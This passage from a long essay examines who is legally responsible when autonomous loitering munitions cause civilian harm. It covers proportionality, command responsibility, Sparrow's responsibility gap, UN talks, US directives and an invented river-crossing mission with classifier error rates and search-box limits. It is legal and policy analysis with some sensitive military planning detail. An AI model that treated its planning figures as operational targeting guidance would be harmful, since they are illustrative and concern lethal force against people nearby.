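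That alone doesn't make the munition unlawful, since states have never read the Protocol as forbidding artillery shells. A better argument against using it is that choosing a munition nobody could stop may itself have been a breach if the battery could have destroyed the tanks just as well, with an observer ready to call "check firing". If only the munition could reach the wood, using it may be lawful, but the commander then has more reason to shorten the search and get a fresh report on the road.

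The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves open whether the launch and the search form a single attack or each dive is a separate one. If they form a single attack, the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage once, at noon. If each dive is a separate attack, somebody should weigh them again before every dive. A single judgement is reasonable for a twenty-minute search of one wood but absurd for a weapon that searches a province for a week.

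Courts judge a commander on what she could know at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly expected a Soviet advance that never came. But an honest belief is not always enough. For excessive civilian harm, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

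If one civilian arrives in the box every two hours on average, the rate used earlier, the chance of at least one arriving within an hour of the commander's last look is 39 per cent. She doesn't know that these particular cars will come, but she can hardly claim that civilian arrivals were unforeseeable.

Similarly, the commander doesn't have to foresee each error the munition might make, such as sunlight on one wet roof confusing the classifier, but she does have to take account of the error rates that testers reported and the mistakes that her own unit has seen. If she knows that nobody has tried the classifier over a town, she should expect errors there even though she can't say which. Buchan and Tsagourias write that reasonable commanders wouldn't deploy a weapon if they have no control over it, can't reliably predict its actions or haven't tested it. Taken literally, the first condition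 would rule out any weapon that keeps flying when its communications are jammed, so "control" here has to include limits that the commander sets before launch.

A commander can also rely on other people's information, but not blindly. The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller stresses in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out reasonably available information, and can't excuse themselves by pointing to assurances they should have known were unreliable.

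### Command responsibility for a weapon

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It developed mainly in trials after the Second World War. Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to make sure their troops know the law. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it, if they knew of the breach or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or going to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes command responsibility a basis for conviction at the International Criminal Court.

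The doctrine clearly applies when soldiers commit crimes with autonomous weapons. If a sergeant deliberately sends a munition into a village, and his commander knows and does nothing, she is liable just as if he had used a rifle. The dispute is over whether the munition itself can count as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a cyber weapon can, and most of their reasoning also applies to a munition. They think a prosecutor usually can't show that the commander intended the crime when software makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, so they look for another way to hold her liable.

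A prosecutor must first show that the superior had effective control over a subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias in effect reverse Corn's description of soldiers as autonomous weapons by likening the weapon to a soldier. Both work within a system of orders, limits and supervision, and a commander can instruct, restrict, monitor and withdraw the weapon. They concede that her control becomes doubtful when the weapon acts too fast for her to follow or operates beyond the reach of any signal. She loses control if the weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside its orders.

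The obvious objection is that these rules are about people, and a commander cannot teach a munition its obligations under the Geneva Conventions. The Rome Statute also forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and Buchan and Tsagourias draw an analogy between weapons and soldiers. Defence lawyers would raise this ban, though a court might reply that it applies to the definitions of crimes, not to the ways a person can be liable for them.

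Treating the munition as a subordinate can also help the commander. An ICC chamber has held that a superior must have effective control at least when the crimes are about to happen. At the river, the commander lost all control at noon, so she could argue that she no longer controlled her "subordinate" when it attacked. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that her duty to control it continues after launch, but she can't perform that duty without a link. If the munition is simply a weapon, her responsibility depends on whether she should have launched it, a decision she made when she had full control.

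The prosecutor must also prove that the subordinate committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias consider two ways in which an autonomous weapon could meet this requirement. The first is that the weapon might have the necessary mental state, because its sensors register a situation and its code anticipates the result of an attack. The second, which they prefer, is that the wrongful act is enough, without proof of a mental state. They argue that a commander remains liable when a subordinate kills civilians but has an excuse such as mental impairment, and that the commander's duty to prevent a crime begins before anyone has completed it.

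Neither approach works well for the typical accident. If a classifier's output counts as awareness, a munition that misidentifies a bus as a tank is treated as believing the target is a tank, and the same defence applies as for a soldier who makes that mistake. If the act alone is enough, the soldier's honest mistake also becomes a crime, at least for the purpose of convicting his commander. A classifier has no intentions, unlike an impaired soldier who shoots villagers and may well intend to shoot them. The objection on this element seems decisive to me for weapons that merely misidentify their targets.

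The element of knowledge transfers to autonomous weapons much more easily. A commander has actual knowledge if, for instance, the weapon reports that it has selected a civilian target and she lets it continue. Buchan and Tsagourias wouldn't infer knowledge from reports that are unintelligible, too numerous to read or received only nanoseconds before the attack. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required information that put the commander on notice, but the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard, as an ICC chamber has read it, obliges her to seek that information out. She can't plead technical ignorance or accept whatever the weapon reports. A misidentification in training, a published defect or an update that she neglected to install could each count against her.

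She must then take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power. For a weapon, Buchan and Tsagourias say these measures include testing, limits on time and place, a list of protected targets and live supervision. After a wrongful attack, she should have the fault corrected or withdraw the weapon, since punishing it would be pointless. Where nobody can reach the weapon, they suggest she may even need to warn the enemy that it is out of control. At the river, this could mean telling the infantry to get off the captured tanks and finding some way to warn the drivers.

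If another officer took over the battlegroup at half past twelve, the new commander would inherit a munition already in the air. Tribunals have generally refused to hold a new commander liable for crimes that subordinates committed before the handover, but this attack would not yet have happened. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a successor who learns of such a weapon must do what is reasonable to stop it, and they would extend the duty to dealing with its past crimes.

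Finally, the Rome Statute requires that the crimes happen "as a result" of the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The earlier tribunals required no such link. ICC judges disagreed about it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whom the court convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal two years later. Some asked whether the crimes would very probably not have happened if he had done his duty, while others thought causation was not required. This element may be easier to prove for software than for soldiers. If the munition's last images survived, engineers can run them through a corrected classifier to test whether the correction would have prevented the attack, while there is no such test of whether a stricter order would have stopped soldiers from committing a massacre.

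This doctrine is therefore poorly suited to convicting a commander for what her munition did. Buchan and Tsagourias's account of what she should know and do is still valuable, because much of it also describes what a careful officer would do under Article 57.

### One strike, three versions

Suppose that at 1:04 the munition misidentifies a bus beside the wood as a tank and kills eleven civilians. There is no tank near the bus, so the deaths bring no military advantage. Who is liable depends on what people knew before noon.

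In the first version, the battlegroup's practice flights had shown that the classifier often marks buses with luggage racks as tanks. The commander had read the report and knew that such buses used the road, but she launched because the tanks were about to move. She violated Article 57. To convict her at the ICC, a prosecutor would probably need to show that she was virtually certain a bus would be hit, which is difficult if she only hoped the road would stay empty. A court that accepts recklessness could convict her more easily, and a national court might consider a manslaughter charge.

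In the second version, the defence ministry had certified that the classifier wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 5,000. The true figure was one in 50, which the testers missed because they had used too few buses. The commander is probably not liable, because she checked that the certificate covered her software and terrain and had seen nothing to contradict it. The testers could face discipline for carelessness, or prosecution if they falsified the results. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer as a commander only in exceptional cases, where the programmer makes the final programming decisions and the commander relies on them without question. They exclude manufacturers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use.

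The state has a weaker defense than its officer if a weapon's legality was carelessly reviewed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. A careless review is the state's own conduct, so the state can't excuse it by pointing out that the officer relied on another department.

In the third version, nobody committed a crime or neglected a duty. The tests were thorough, the road was empty a minute before the search began, and the classifier misidentified the bus under a combination of conditions that no competent engineer would have thought to test.

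| | Known fault | Faulty official tests | Unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's own decision | Breach of Article 57; a war crime only with the required state of mind | Not liable if she relied on the tests reasonably | Not liable |
| Command responsibility, if a weapon can be a subordinate | Commander probably liable | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| Command responsibility, if it can't | A superior who knew of a crime by the commander and did nothing | Nobody, unless a subordinate committed a crime | Nobody |
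| Discipline | Commander | Careless testers and perhaps their managers | Nobody |
| State responsibility | Yes | Probably, for the poor review | Probably not, though the state may pay voluntarily |

The families in the third version may have no legal claim, although their loss is the same. Some lawyers would hold the state responsible even for a reasonable mistake about a target, but this is contested. The army can use the excuse of a reasonable mistake only once, because after the first bus strike it knows of the fault. If it then neither investigates nor warns other units, the next such strike will be much more like the first version.

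### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for civilian deaths. He considered three candidates for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns later. The commander's orders don't fully determine what the machine does. The machine itself can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of these deaths, and that it would therefore be unethical for armies to use such weapons.

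Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and choose for reasons of their own, which the munition at the river cannot do. An officer who carelessly launches a munition with a fixed classifier, box and time is responsible in the ordinary way. Sparrow's argument becomes stronger as orders leave more to the software. If a munition acting on the commander's intent attacks a bridging vehicle and kills the refugees sheltering behind it, the commander can say with some justification that she never chose the target.

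One reply, from Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account and give the volunteer a strong motive to demand good tests. But accepting blame doesn't make someone deserve it, and a criminal court shouldn't imprison a person who did nothing wrong merely because they agreed to it.

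Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead argued that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Societies accept bridges and medicines that occasionally kill people without anyone being at fault, as long as regulators keep the risk low enough. I find this largely persuasive for the third bus, because an unforeseeable death from a shell leaves the same gap. The comparison is less convincing when the risk falls on people across the river, who don't benefit from the weapon and had no say in the standard.

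Miller argues that a commander who can't foresee a particular failure can still train her forces, investigate what happened and prevent it from happening again, and can be held responsible if she does those things badly. He would therefore define meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Commanders would have to be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate its unexpected actions effectively.

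That last requirement points to an existing gap. The second and third versions of the strike look identical from the road, and so does the first if the practice-flight report goes missing. To tell them apart, investigators need the software version, the test records and any footage from the munition's camera, but the munition destroys itself when it attacks. Knowledge is also scattered among testers, programmers, staff officers and the commander, each of whom may have acted reasonably on a small part of it. With present weapons, being unable to prove who is responsible is a more likely problem than Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible.

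The rules could also reward ignorance. If an officer is liable for the faults she knew about, she has a reason not to order practice flights. The "should have known" standard partly counters this. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of individual fault. That would compensate the families in all three versions and make poor testing expensive, but it wouldn't assign the blame that Sparrow thought a just war requires.

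### What states have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles aren't binding, and they don't specify whether the tester, the commander or the minister should be held responsible.

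Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said in March 2026 that some states wanted new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", according to ThePrint. The law already places obligations on states and individuals rather than on machines. In September, after three years of work, the group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

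The elements define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, produced by speech-recognition software, the chair explains that a class of targets is not a "specific group of targets", much as in the American directive. The munition at the river would therefore count as an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

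GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". American and Turkish delegates quoted the later text's wording as "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. Judgement and control are meant to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said people could exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, from a preparatory meeting a week later.

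Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control in every phase, and that weapons may act autonomously within limits a human has already authorised. On this reading, the commander at the river exercised the necessary control at noon. Austria joined the consensus while insisting that humans must always remain in control, so the agreed words evidently do not settle the main disagreement.

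In the last days of the talks, the text lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The chair said the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which would help a commander before launch. The loss of traceability matters more afterwards, when investigators have to work out which version of the bus strike happened. France listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects that still need work.

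At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons and for states to share their national practices voluntarily. It has long resisted "meaningful human control", which it said in 2019 "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". It preferred to ask whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that the weapons could reduce harm.

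In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a serious risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out targets such as a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and be back in ordinary use by the afternoon. A commander could send a munition after tanks but not buses, though the rule couldn't prevent the munition from misidentifying a bus as a tank.

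Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and said that another round of discussion without a clear aim wouldn't resolve the remaining issues. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiations before the review conference in November.

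CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the UN conference, which ended on 21 November, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television. The expert group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

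The Assembly doesn't need consensus, so those states could pursue a treaty elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in Geneva. For related reasons, South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence what their allies buy and what courts consider reasonable, but it wouldn't directly change the obligations of a Russian or American officer who launches a munition that nobody can recall.

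## Dividing authority from government to combat team

A government can limit its own officers without a treaty. It can decide which weapons its forces may have, which headquarters may launch them and which limits subordinates may not change. Armies already divide authority over artillery and air strikes in this way. For autonomous weapons, however, the published American rules cover who approves a weapon in much more detail than who may launch it.

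### What Washington reserves to itself

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

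At this later review, the officials check that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have reviewed it. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revision did not add the requirement.

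Each approval covers a particular use. If the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region of the world, must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval. A general could not, for example, use a munition approved for tanks in open desert against lorries in a town without a new review.

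The main exemption from the senior review is for supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so the munition at the river doesn't need the review if its makers intend it only for attacks on a formation that an operator has picked out. A commander who then sends it to look for any tank of that model breaks the directive, even though nobody has altered the munition.

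The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch calls a loophole. The group also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That statement is seven years old, and it doesn't show whether the forces were developing no weapons that needed review or had designed them all to fit an exemption.

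The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Deveraux reads this as requiring the weapon to destroy itself or return to base, but the directive doesn't require either. A munition that stopped attacking and circled until it could land disarmed would also comply.

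The directive sets no maximum time or area and does not specify what rank may launch the weapon. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not to the lowest possible level. That is sensible, because a weapon could reach the lowest level by never firing, but an officer planning a mission still has to find out what level is acceptable and who decides.

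### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September, so some of the 2023 rules may already be out of date. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal briefing, suggests the update could radically change the American approach. The president's memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

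One aim is to keep suppliers out of the chain of command, so contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which the forces rely. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. No army could accept a supplier's veto during a battle. But the engineers who built a classifier may be the first to discover a fault in it, so they need a quick way to reach an officer who can take the weapon out of use.

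According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. An appendix makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their areas, whatever automated tools they use. If a commander chooses the hour in which a munition searches for targets and software determines the moment of attack, she would still be responsible for the timing.

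The Pentagon went beyond its general assurance about a human in the loop when an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Patriot and Phalanx can do so in their automatic modes, so the statement is true only if "AI" excludes the software in those systems. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit in the future, but that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

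On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use. The United States has eleven combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A project team is to have the new command working by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team set a deadline of 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee to lead the command.

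It is unclear how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, while The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and that Congress might have to pass legislation to grant the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. A Senate committee has proposed its own version with more limited buying powers. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

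The command's approved mission is mainly to build and supply unmanned weapons quickly, and combatant commanders would choose from what it offers. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders promised that each theatre would "build its own mix" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The arrangement leaves the launch decision with the existing chain of command, but a headquarters outside that chain could influence what the software does. If it updated munitions already at the front, the officers who had planned around the old version would need to know before the next launch.

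### Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts that this involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The munition at the river might therefore be allowed under the policy, depending on how tightly its commander had limited the search.

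Australia took a similar position in a 2019 paper for the UN talks. The paper described a "system of control" with layers that include legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This system resembles Ekelhof's distributed control and has the same weakness when the target area changes after the last check.

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. The principles require that people remain accountable and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't allocate launch authority to a division or a battalion. Member governments decide which weapons their own forces use, and often attach national restrictions to the troops they lend to an operation.

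These restrictions can complicate a loan of weapons. If an American brigade lends autonomous munitions to a British combat team under its command, the British major remains bound by British law and policy, even with the brigade's permission to launch. Both staffs therefore need to compare their rules before the munitions arrive.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux thinks the American directive leaves a gap between approving a weapon and using it. He counts the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the short document and wants the Pentagon to specify what a commander must do before launch. The four parts of his framework are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

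Certification concerns the people who plan and launch attacks. The directive already tells the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training. Deveraux would add a formal qualification, with classroom study and graded missions in simulation, modelled on the army's course for soldiers who call in artillery and air strikes. He would also make one organisation, such as the army's artillery or aviation school, responsible for doctrine and training. He fears that the services would otherwise hand out autonomous weapons as if they were another kind of ammunition.

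He proposes that when a certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the planning should count as the appropriate human judgement. He draws on Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who considers the standard met if the attack follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful one. This gives officers a clear test, but the test would also need to limit how old the last surveillance report can be.

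Deveraux would let release authority vary with the theatre and the weapon. A joint task force or a division would control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory. Authority over less controversial ones could go down to a brigade or even a battalion, which is roughly a battlegroup. He warns that if only the defense secretary or a combatant commander could approve a launch, a tactical tool would become a strategic weapon that armies seldom used.

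His precedents are two older American weapons. The Army Tactical Missile System is a truck-launched missile with a range of about 300 kilometres. The Family of Scatterable Mines consists of mines that artillery, aircraft or vehicles spread over the ground, and that destroy themselves after a set time. Older US Army doctrine allowed commanders to delegate authority to use some of these mines to battalion level if the mines lasted no more than 24 hours, but only to brigade level if they lasted longer. A battalion can usually foresee whether its own side will need a road later the same day, but not whether another division will need it several days later.

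The mines are the better precedent for a munition that searches, because the old rule for them depended on how long the danger lasted, while Deveraux's example of controversial weapons depends mostly on depth. A weapon that searches for radars in empty country 200 kilometres behind the front may endanger fewer civilians than one that searches for vehicles beside a village three kilometres away. Distance still matters, since a deep attack can have political consequences that only a senior headquarters can judge. But a rule based on distance alone would give a battalion commander the most freedom where friendly troops and civilians are closest.

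He recognises part of this problem. In a thought experiment about future missions, he assumes that the first of these weapons will operate far from friendly forces and civilians. That is a cautious way to introduce them, but it fits poorly with giving them to battalions, which fight beside other battalions and often near villages.

His restrictions would begin with broad prohibitions from the Pentagon, which could forbid attacks on people, for instance, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. He prefers this to a short list of permitted targets, which he thinks would make the weapons much less useful. Staffs would then use his checklist to limit each mission in time and place and to set the types of target allowed in each phase of an operation. Unit orders would state what justifies using the weapon at all, such as poor communications or a lack of air support.

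One of his examples is a group of loitering munitions that watches a supply road and might attack only when it detects at least three vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. That could work on a road that only an army uses, but on an ordinary road three buses or a delivery of heating fuel might also meet these criteria. His other version, an aerial minefield that attacks only armoured or tracked vehicles, is much safer for civilians, and operators could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass.

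Calling these munitions a minefield is also a problem because the directive excludes mines. A munition that flies around searching for tanks is clearly the kind of weapon the senior review is meant to cover, and a new name shouldn't exempt it.

In Deveraux's framework, accountability is mainly about learning from mistakes. Units would report every mission, and investigators would include people able to find technical faults. A shared database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation, would warn other users. He considers incidents inevitable once forces use these weapons widely, and doesn't think every incident should lead to a commander or an operator losing their job. Officers are more likely to report a mistake if the report won't automatically end their careers. However, he says much less about who could order every unit to stop using a weapon while investigators look for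 the fault.

### A possible division of authority

Deveraux doesn't say what each headquarters would need to know. The table gives one possible division, based on his proposals and on how armies already handle rules of engagement and control measures.

| Level | Decides | Needs to know | Can change | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Which weapons the forces may have, what they may attack and the longest they may operate without contact | Test results, legal advice and political risks | Approvals, general limits and software versions | Serious incidents, to the legislature |
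| Joint headquarters | Which level may launch each weapon, and whether to make deep attacks | The campaign as a whole, allies' restrictions and faults seen in other units | Release authority; it can also ground a weapon throughout the operation | Incidents and suspected faults, to government |
| Division or brigade | The search area, the time window and what the weapon does if it loses contact | Recent surveillance, civilian movement, aircraft and neighbouring units | Any of these, within limits from above | Launches, losses of contact and results, to joint headquarters |
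| Battlegroup | Whether its own troops' movements allow the mission to start | The position of every patrol | It can delay, shrink or cancel the mission | Changes in friendly positions and any wrongful attack, to brigade |
| Combat team | When to launch within the window, and whether to continue | What its soldiers can see now | It can hold, shrink or cancel the mission | What the weapons did and what people nearby saw, to battlegroup |

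Only the headquarters that set an attack's limits, or one above it, has the authority to widen them, but every level can make them stricter. Commanders already treat rules of engagement this way. The case for this rule is even stronger for an autonomous weapon, because a person needs to know about everyone in the added area to widen the search, but may need only one fact to stop the attack.

Making an attack too easy to stop is also risky, because a nervous officer at any of several headquarters could cancel a mission on which soldiers' lives depend. Armies would therefore want a record of who stopped an attack and why, as they do for launches. A warship or base under missile attack has no time for the approvals in the table, so the officer on the spot needs authority to switch on the defences without asking.

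### An invented mission at a river crossing

In an invented mission, a combat team of 120 soldiers holds a bridge that a division needs the next day. Enemy armour will probably attack from the far bank at dawn, so brigade lends the major in command eight loitering munitions that attack armoured vehicles. Two certified operators come with them, and each munition has a radio link.

The government approved this type of munition months ago for use against tracked armoured vehicles in open country. It forbade attacks on people and allowed no more than ten minutes without human contact. The joint headquarters kept control of deep attacks but let brigades approve searches close to their own troops.

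Brigade staff choose a 3-by-2-kilometre box of farmland beyond the bridge, leaving out a nearby village. They set a window from 5:00 to 6:00 a.m., look at recent footage from a surveillance drone and consult the brigade's lawyer. Each munition may attack for ten minutes before an operator has to renew its permission. If nobody does, it must fly to a marsh inside the box, circle there without attacking, and land disarmed when its battery runs low. The brigadier approves the mission and lets the major decide when to launch.

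At 5:00 the major is ready, but battlegroup tells him to wait. Four tracked reconnaissance vehicles from another combat team are late coming back through the box, and the classifier might classify them as enemy. Three cross the bridge at 5:14. The fourth has broken down near the southern edge of the box, and its crew are trying to repair it. Battlegroup removes the southernmost strip, a kilometre deep and 2 kilometres wide, which leaves 4 square kilometres to search. It doesn't need to ask brigade, because the new box lies wholly inside the old one.

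The major launches four munitions at 5:20. One destroys an enemy tank at 5:26, and at 5:30 an operator renews permission for the other three. Two minutes later, jamming cuts the link.

At 5:36, twelve civilian vehicles leave the village and drive into the box. The combat team's observer sees them immediately, but the operators can't contact the munitions, which may continue to attack until 5:40. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, as in the earlier example. If one munition sees all twelve vehicles, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. If all three munitions see them and make independent errors, the chance that at least one vehicle is flagged rises to about 30 per cent. If the munitions tend to make the same errors, the chance stays nearer 11 per cent, but all three might attack the same vehicle.

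If brigade had required renewal every five minutes, the permission would have run out at 5:35, a minute before the civilians arrived. The major could have chosen five minutes himself, because that limit would have been stricter. But the enemy could then have stopped every munition from attacking by jamming for at most five minutes, and the operators would have had to renew permissions twice as often. Brigade can sensibly choose a longer interval for empty farmland than for fields beside an inhabited village, where people are likely to flee once they hear explosions.

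In this case no munition attacks the convoy. All three stop searching at 5:40 and circle over the marsh. The link returns at 5:43, but the operator doesn't renew their permission, because the civilians are still in the box.

Meanwhile, three enemy tanks have moved north of the box to get round it. The major asks brigade to extend the search area by 500 metres. He can see the tanks but not the far side of a low ridge, where brigade's surveillance drone shows more villagers travelling on tractors. After six minutes brigade refuses. By then the tanks are close to the bridge. The combat team has to stop them with its own anti-tank missiles, and two soldiers die.

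Brigade had good reason to refuse, but its refusal may have led to those two deaths. If the major had been able to extend the box himself, he might have saved them, but he would have sent the munitions towards people he didn't know about. Brigade could at least have reduced the delay by preparing a northern extension beforehand and keeping the drone over it. An officer would then have needed only to check the ridge again before answering.

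Within the hour, the major sends a first report with the times of launch and lost contact, the one confirmed hit, the arrival of the convoy and the position of the three warheads in the marsh. The operators also record the software version. Once engineers have made the munitions safe, they can examine the stored images to see whether the classifier flagged any of the civilian vehicles during the four dangerous minutes.

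A unit that reports only deaths would discard this evidence because nothing visibly went wrong. If the images show that the classifier marked a tractor as a tank, the joint headquarters can suspend that software version before another unit uses it. If they show no such error, the headquarters may still shorten how long weapons may operate without contact wherever the enemy has the same jammers.

### The case against keeping authority too high

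Reserving authority for senior headquarters can make a weapon arrive too late. Suppose only a joint task force could approve the mission at the bridge. A request from the combat team would go through battlegroup, brigade and division before reaching the task force. If each of the four headquarters took four minutes, the answer would take at least sixteen minutes. A tank column moving at 20 km/h covers more than five kilometres in that time and could cross the entire box.

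In Hawley's view, Patriot became almost useless for this reason in 2003, once the US Air Force insisted on approving each launch. Army commanders who expect such delays may stop asking for autonomous munitions and use artillery instead. Artillery might be safer for civilians if an observer can watch the shells land, but more dangerous if the only alternative is to shell the whole area.

Faster communications would shorten the delay, but they could also lead senior officers to intervene more. In a 2020 article, *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Rosario Simonetti and Paolo Tripodi warned that automated command systems could encourage senior officers to centralise decisions, at the expense of mission command. A general who can watch the bridge on a screen may begin directing the combat team. The Pentagon is building what its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, calls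 "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders better information sooner. Such a network could show a major what is behind the ridge, but it could also make it easier for a general to take over the major's decision.

The general's screen might well have shown the villagers on their tractors, but it would have been less likely to show that only three of the four reconnaissance vehicles due had crossed the bridge. A general who spends ten minutes on one crossing also isn't looking at the rest of the division's front. If senior officers regularly overrule majors in small actions, the majors will learn to wait for instructions, which is dangerous when jamming cuts them off.

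### The case against pushing it too low

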